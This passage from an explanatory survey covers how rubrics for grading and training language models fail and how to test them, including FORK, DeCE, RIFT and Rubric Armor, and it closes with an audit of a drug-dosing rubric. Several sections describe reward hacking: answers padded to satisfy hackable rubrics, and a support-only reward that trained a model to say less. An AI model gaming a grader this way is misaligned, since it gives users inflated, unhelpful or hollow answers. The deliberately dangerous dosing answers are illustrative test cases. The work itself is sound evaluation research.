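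Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall grade of the five models tested, 3.56 out of 4, but that single grade hides its low precision. Its median recall was close to 1, while its median precision was only about 0.42. A smaller model trained on legal texts had the highest precision, about 0.50, but lower recall. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) uses a similar pair of scores for legal answers, but its precision weighs correct points against irrelevant ones, so "precision" can mean different things in different tests.

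Yu and colleagues report that DeCE has a correlation of 0.78 with expert judgement, compared with 0.35 for a model that gives a single overall score. *Thomson* (2026), a later report from DeCE's developers, repeats the result. For these figures, experts scored precision and recall on 100 answers, and the comparison combined the two scores with β set to 2. When experts instead gave each answer one overall grade, the single score agreed with them better, at 0.59 against 0.46 for DeCE. Each method agreed best with experts who judged the same way it did. DeCE is therefore a good substitute for experts who are counting supported claims and missing requirements, but there is no evidence here that it captures their overall opinion better than a single score does.

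DeCE's advantage also came from recall. Its recall scores correlated with the experts' at 0.80, compared with 0.56 for GPTScore, an earlier method. For precision, the correlation was 0.69 for both methods, so checking claims one by one matched the experts' scores no better than asking a model for a precision score directly.

### Needed according to the same rubric

FORK's biggest weakness is its definition of "needed". A unit gets credit only by addressing a criterion, and under the grader's instructions, a unit with no credit is never necessary. Correct content that the rubric writer didn't foresee therefore counts as padding.

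Suppose the short dosing answer gains a fourth sentence that correctly warns the man about a dangerous side effect. No criterion covers side effects, so precision falls to 3/4 and F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.67. F1 falls by the same amount if the fourth sentence instead advises him to take four tablets at once after a missed day. The flat sum did not penalize either sentence, but FORK penalizes the useful warning as much as the dangerous advice.

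For the same reason, FORK still scores the long answer that recommends 100 mg higher than the version that refers the man to a pharmacist. Precision is 0.50 for both, because the sentence about the dose fails for being wrong and the sentence about the pharmacist fails for meeting no criterion. The dangerous version has higher recall, so it scores 0.57 and the other scores 0.50. Precision counts every unit equally, so a fatal dose lowers it no more than a small mistake in a side remark.

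Nobody has measured how much useful content FORK discourages. It could be a lot, because in most of the HealthBench answers that Farrow and colleagues altered, no criterion covered the content they changed. Ryu and colleagues tested their labels by deleting units from 40 untrained answers, starting with the units labelled unneeded. Recall hardly fell until 40% of the units were gone. But recall counts only content the rubric covers, so the test can't show whether the deleted content would have been useful to a patient.

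A poor criterion can cause the opposite mistake by giving credit to a sentence that serves only that criterion. Yang and colleagues print a rubric from the same medical collection for a question about the age at which children get a certain elbow injury. The rubric requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and two medical names for the injury, each used at least twice.

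Grader accuracy is another limit. Ryu and colleagues compared five candidate graders with the majority verdict of three leading models. When asked directly whether a unit was needed, the grader they chose had a correlation of only 0.53 with that verdict, and the best of the five reached 0.58, so they replaced the direct question with shared credit. The chosen grader's correlation was higher for setting the threshold (0.76) and for factual correctness (0.70), but they report no such check for matching units to criteria, the step on which the credit depends. The grader also judges factual correctness from memory, so it may pass a false claim when its own knowledge is wrong.

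Yu and colleagues face the same problem of unforeseen content, because a valid precedent that is missing from the reference answer lowers precision. This is partly why they give recall more weight. They also suggest accepting precedents that establish the same rule, and having experts review authorities that the grader often rejects, so that valid ones can be added to the helpful part of the reference. Expert review would suit FORK too. If many good answers contain the same uncredited warning, the rubric probably lacks a criterion.

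### Charging too much

A charge for bad content can also teach a model to say less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared rewards for long factual answers. One reward paid 1 if every factual sentence had support, in a supplied document or in general knowledge, and 0 otherwise. Another paid only for covering a rubric. A third combined the two, with half the weight on support, 40% on coverage and 10% on whether a judge preferred the answer to the untrained model's. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

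| Reward used in training | Answers with no unsupported claim | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

The combined reward was the only one that improved support, coverage and results on two further tests over the untrained model. In early runs with a second model, the support reward shortened answers so quickly that Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short ones.

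Their penalty is harsher than FORK's because a single unsupported sentence removes the whole reward for support. FORK deducts a little for each bad sentence, and its harmonic mean gives no reward to an answer that is precise but covers none of the rubric. This probably explains why FORK's answers ended up longer than the untrained model's.

The right penalty also depends on the task. In creative writing, the coverage-only model beat a fixed opponent in 37.6% of comparisons and the combined model in 29.2%. The support-only model won only 10.8%, compared with 20.8% for the untrained model. A story has few claims to verify, and a reader may enjoy details that a rubric writer wouldn't consider necessary.

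## How can a rubric be tested before it is trusted?

Every repair so far depends on the criteria it works with. FORK, for example, treats a useful warning as padding if no criterion asks for it. A rubric's author can look for missing criteria before using the rubric to test or train a model.

Graders can agree and still be wrong, which limits the most familiar check, whether graders agree. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared six sources of general rubrics, which are meant for use with many different questions. The source with the highest agreement between graders was not the one whose rubrics were hardest to satisfy with bad answers. One example in the paper is a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. A grader using it might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days to return electronics when the policy allows 30. Several graders could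 all miss the error and agree perfectly.

### Reading the rubric against a list of faults

The easiest test uses only the question and the rubric. Aich and colleagues developed RIFT, a list of nine common rubric faults, from experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics. Most of the examples here are theirs.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" |
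| Ungrounded verification | "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, with no totals supplied |
| Non-atomic | one 10-point item for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Missing criteria | the task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
| Rigid | requires one software library when others would do |
| Redundant | separate points for "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
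| Misaligned | requires academic citations in a haiku about winter |
| Hackable | 5 points for at least ten pros and 5 for at least ten cons |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 5 points for a memo's filename and 1 for its recommendation |

A rubric is hackable if an answer could easily get full marks and still be poor. This is likely when most of the points depend on the number of tips, citations, sections or similar items, and no criterion checks that they are relevant, distinct and correct. Under the rubric in the table, a writer could fill both lists with trivia. RIFT's contrasting example also counts items, but it gives a point for each of five study tips only if the tip doesn't repeat another and includes a concrete example of how to apply it, so padding gets no points.

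Aich and colleagues tested whether measurements could identify these faults. They took the 60 expert rubrics in which they had found high failure score retention and some backwards weights, and made 720 faulty versions by planting one kind of fault in each. For example, a model made rubrics hackable by replacing real requirements with checks for keywords, headings or length. The researchers then measured 17 properties of each rubric, such as how essential simulated experts considered its criteria. On the 480 versions with half of the criteria altered, a statistical classifier identified which of eight faults had been planted 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to name the fault after reading the rubric, was right 56.7% of the time.

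The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it used the change from each rubric's original version, which an author checking a new rubric wouldn't have. Claude saw only one version, and its test also included the 60 originals. Claude recognised only 18% of those as free of faults, which suggests that a model asked to look for faults will usually report one. The experiment shows that different faults leave different traces, but it doesn't yet show that an author can use those traces to diagnose a new rubric.

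The measurements have limits. Merging several criteria into one made the rubric look more relevant, because a merged item covers more of the task. When Aich and colleagues changed only the weights, 16 of the 17 measurements didn't change, so a rubric's author has to check the weights separately.

### How far the flags depend on the model

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applies an earlier version of RIFT to the 1,135 physician-written criteria in HealthBench Professional. That version lists eight faults and treats "misaligned" and "rigid" as one. The table shows the percentage of criteria that GPT-5.4 flagged and the percentage that a majority of five models flagged.

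| Fault | GPT-5.4 | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4 | 55.9 |
| Subjective | 40.7 | 16.4 |
| Non-atomic | 29.6 | 11.3 |
| Ungrounded | 23.3 | 20.6 |

The models often disagreed about which criteria were faulty. Average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 when they judged whether an answer met a criterion. The share of rubrics flagged as hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%. The flags are better used as a list of criteria to reread than as a count of real faults, because no clinicians checked them.

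Dixit and Hosseini did show that one of the faults, giving full credit for "at least one of the following", changes scores. They split each of these criteria into equal parts and had the same grader score the same answers again. For a 6-point criterion with three options, an answer that includes one option earns 6 points before the split and 2 after it. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8.2 to 15.9 points. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores by 18.9 points, because answers could now earn partial credit. The ranking of six models stayed the same when one grader scored them all.

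They recommend writing the parts as separate items, but acknowledge that the physician may have meant "at least one" literally. In that case, splitting them does harm. If any one of three treatments is enough, the split rubric rewards answers for listing all three.

### Writing a bad answer that passes

A rubric's author can also test it by trying to write a bad answer that it would accept. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models do this repeatedly and repair the rubric each time. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name of the capital.

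Each round has four steps:

1. A model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
2. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks.
3. A judge that hasn't seen the rubric checks that the defect is real and serious.
4. A model revises the rubric to catch the defect.

The system accepts a revised rubric only if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer confirms that the new criteria catch the defect and keep the other valid requirements. Without the reviewer's check, the system could accept a rubric that rejected every answer.

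Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave that answer the higher score 77.09% of the time, compared with 70.11% for the unrepaired ones, with ties counting as half. The method from *Chasing the Tail*, which refines rubrics by comparing strong answers, reached 73.97%. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, averaging 4.66 criteria instead of 4.36 on one benchmark.

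Writing the bad answer out in full seems to matter. When the model only described possible defects and the system repaired the rubric from those descriptions, accuracy was 71.69%, barely better than with no repair. A description can be wrong about what the rubric would accept, which anyone can check by grading an actual answer.

The main weakness is that the same model wrote the bad answers, judged the defects and repaired the rubrics, so a false belief could survive every step. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on who decides that an answer is bad. It uses questions that the supplied documents can't answer. One demands a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one item for 0.0%, as if the lack of trials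 proved that the drug has no effect. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the documents don't support any figure, scored 36.

On 45 such questions, Qin and colleagues kept the rubrics, answers and scores the same and changed only the model setup that decided whether an answer went beyond the evidence. The share of rubrics counted as failures was 33.3% with the first setup, 66.7% with the second and 75.6% with the third. All 15 rubrics that failed with the first setup also failed with the other two, so those failures are fairly reliable, but the overall failure rate isn't. For a rubric that matters, a human expert should confirm that the answer labeled bad is actually bad.

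Repairs can also make a rubric too strict. Qin and colleagues include 48 answerable questions, most of which look like the impossible ones, to check that a rubric doesn't simply reward refusal. Roy and colleagues reject any rewording that lowers agreement between graders too much. Their repairs reduced the success rate of attempts to produce a bad answer with a high score from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement hardly changed.

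### Changing one criterion at a time

A rubric can give credit twice for the same content, which is hard to see from its wording alone. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They took GPT-5.6-Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions and had the model make the smallest edit that would change the verdict on one criterion. A grader then checked whether the verdicts on other criteria had changed too.

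When the edit made the answer fail a criterion it had met, the answer also stopped meeting at least one other criterion in the same physician-written rubric in 53% of cases. When the edit made the answer meet a criterion it had failed, it also began to meet another in 29% of cases.

The higher figure probably overstates the double credit. Edits that made a criterion fail changed about 60 words on average, compared with 33 for the others, so they were more likely to remove something that a different criterion legitimately required. Two criteria can also fail together without duplicating each other. For example, a program has to run before it can pass its tests, but a rubric may reasonably reward both. The test finds pairs of criteria for an author to reread, but it can't reveal errors that no criterion covers.

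Skalnes and colleagues used the same method to compare model-written rubrics with the physicians'. Answers edited to fail every criterion in a model-written rubric also failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. Editing answers to pass every criterion helped much less. Only rubrics written by Opus 5 produced a statistically significant gain, with the edited answers meeting 11% of the physicians' criteria they had previously failed. A model-written rubric may therefore be useful for detecting when answers get worse but still be a poor target for training.

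### Changing length and format

Making an answer longer without changing its content should not change its score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RubricAtlas* with rubrics for financial research reports. Padding the reports produced no detectable increase in the score, while deleting relevant passages lowered the scores for the analyses affected. The deletions are necessary because a grader that ignored the text would also give a padded report the same score. But these scores measure only whether the required analysis is present, so a rubric could pass both tests and still miss a false figure.

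Testing whether a rubric rewards length requires grading a shorter and a longer version of the same answer, because a correlation between length and score can't separate the effect of length from that of content. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation between length and score on the same question of 0.60 to 0.74 for all six graders. Yet answers from a model that averaged about 230 characters scored 0.875, and those from a model that averaged about 520 scored 0.868. The paper concludes that graders reward coverage, which also makes answers longer. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the wordier model might have made up for weaker content with length.

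*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 1,147 answer pairs in which the worse answer often looks better. The researchers selected many pairs because the worse answer was better formatted, more confident in tone or at least 1.5 times as long. Experts wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers. The table shows how often three of the graders chose the better answer.

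| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, and some graders did worse because the pairs were chosen to mislead. Each grader stayed the same across its row, so the differences within a row show how much the rubric matters. The figures don't measure how often rubrics fail on ordinary answers. In one case, a user asks how much 120,000 in savings will grow to after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate, while the model's rubric rewards one that assumes 3% and calculates the total. Having a model write up to 32 rubrics for each question didn't close the gap.

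*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) isolates the effect of appearance more directly by keeping the better answer concise and changing only the style of the worse one. When the worse answer had more detail or formatting, rubrics generally picked the better answer less often, especially on chat and safety questions.

Tests like these require someone to know which answer is better. *FinProBench* (2026) compares an expert's work with deliberately worsened versions before it accepts a rubric. Those versions must actually be worse for the test to work. Skalnes and colleagues found that HealthBench's own rubrics scored a physician's answer above a supposedly bad one only about 60% of the time. The bad answers came from a model told to satisfy the rubric for an unrelated question, which does little to weaken a strong model's answer. A rubric's author does better to introduce a specific mistake.

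### An audit of the dosing rubric

An author could apply these tests to the dosing rubric in five steps.

**1. One test is to read the rubric against the nine faults.** Criterion 2 is rigid, because it requires the formula's name even when the clearance is right. Criterion 8 is also rigid, because it requires headings that nobody asked for. Criterion 7 is ungrounded, because it doesn't say which interactions matter. No criterion penalises a dose above 50 mg. The weighting is poor, because half of the points are for surface features. Strictly speaking, the rubric isn't hackable, because full marks require the right clearance and dose.

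**2. Bad answers.** The rubric's author should write bad answers and see how they score. One could meet all eight criteria, and so score 100%, while also telling the man to take four tablets at once if he misses a day. The author should also look for a bad answer that outscores a good one without getting full marks. RubricArmor looks only for full marks, so it would miss the long answer, which outscores the correct short one despite its wrong dose. A pharmacist who hasn't seen the rubric should confirm that both bad answers are dangerous.

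**3. Change one detail at a time.** The author starts from the short answer and its score of 60%.

| Change to the short answer | Verdicts that change | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Name the formula | 2 passes | 70% |
| Raise the dose to 100 mg | 4 and 5 fail | 25% |
| Change the clearance to 50 | 3 and 4 fail | 30% |

Naming the formula raises the score by 10 percentage points without changing the advice. The second change shows that criteria 4 and 5 overlap. Once the clearance is right, choosing the right band and recommending 50 mg are the same decision, and the rubric gives credit for it twice.

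**4. The tester can change the answer's length and format.** Adding only headings raises the short answer's score to 70%, which confirms that criterion 8 rewards appearance. Adding an irrelevant paragraph, such as one on the hospital's history, tests whether the grader favors longer answers (verbosity bias). Rewriting the criteria may not fix that bias.

**5. Repairing the rubric and rescoring the answers.** The author could drop criteria 2 and 8 and merge 4 and 5 into one seven-point criterion, "recommends 50 mg because the clearance is below 30". A new criterion would subtract 10 points for any advice to take more than 50 mg a day. The positive weights would then add up to 16, and scores below zero would count as zero.

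| Answer | Original rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Short, recommends 50 mg | 60% | 75% |
| Long, recommends 100 mg | 65% | 0% |
| Long, refers the man to a pharmacist | 50% | 38% |
| Meets all eight criteria, but advises four tablets after a missed day | 100% | 38% |

The correct answer now ranks first and the one with the wrong dose ranks last. But the answer with the four-tablet advice ties with the harmless referral, so the author may want a larger penalty or a gate. The author also chose the repairs with these four answers in mind, so a fairer test would use new answers in which someone else has planted errors. For example, the revised rubric would still miss a false claim that the drug is safe to take with alcohol.
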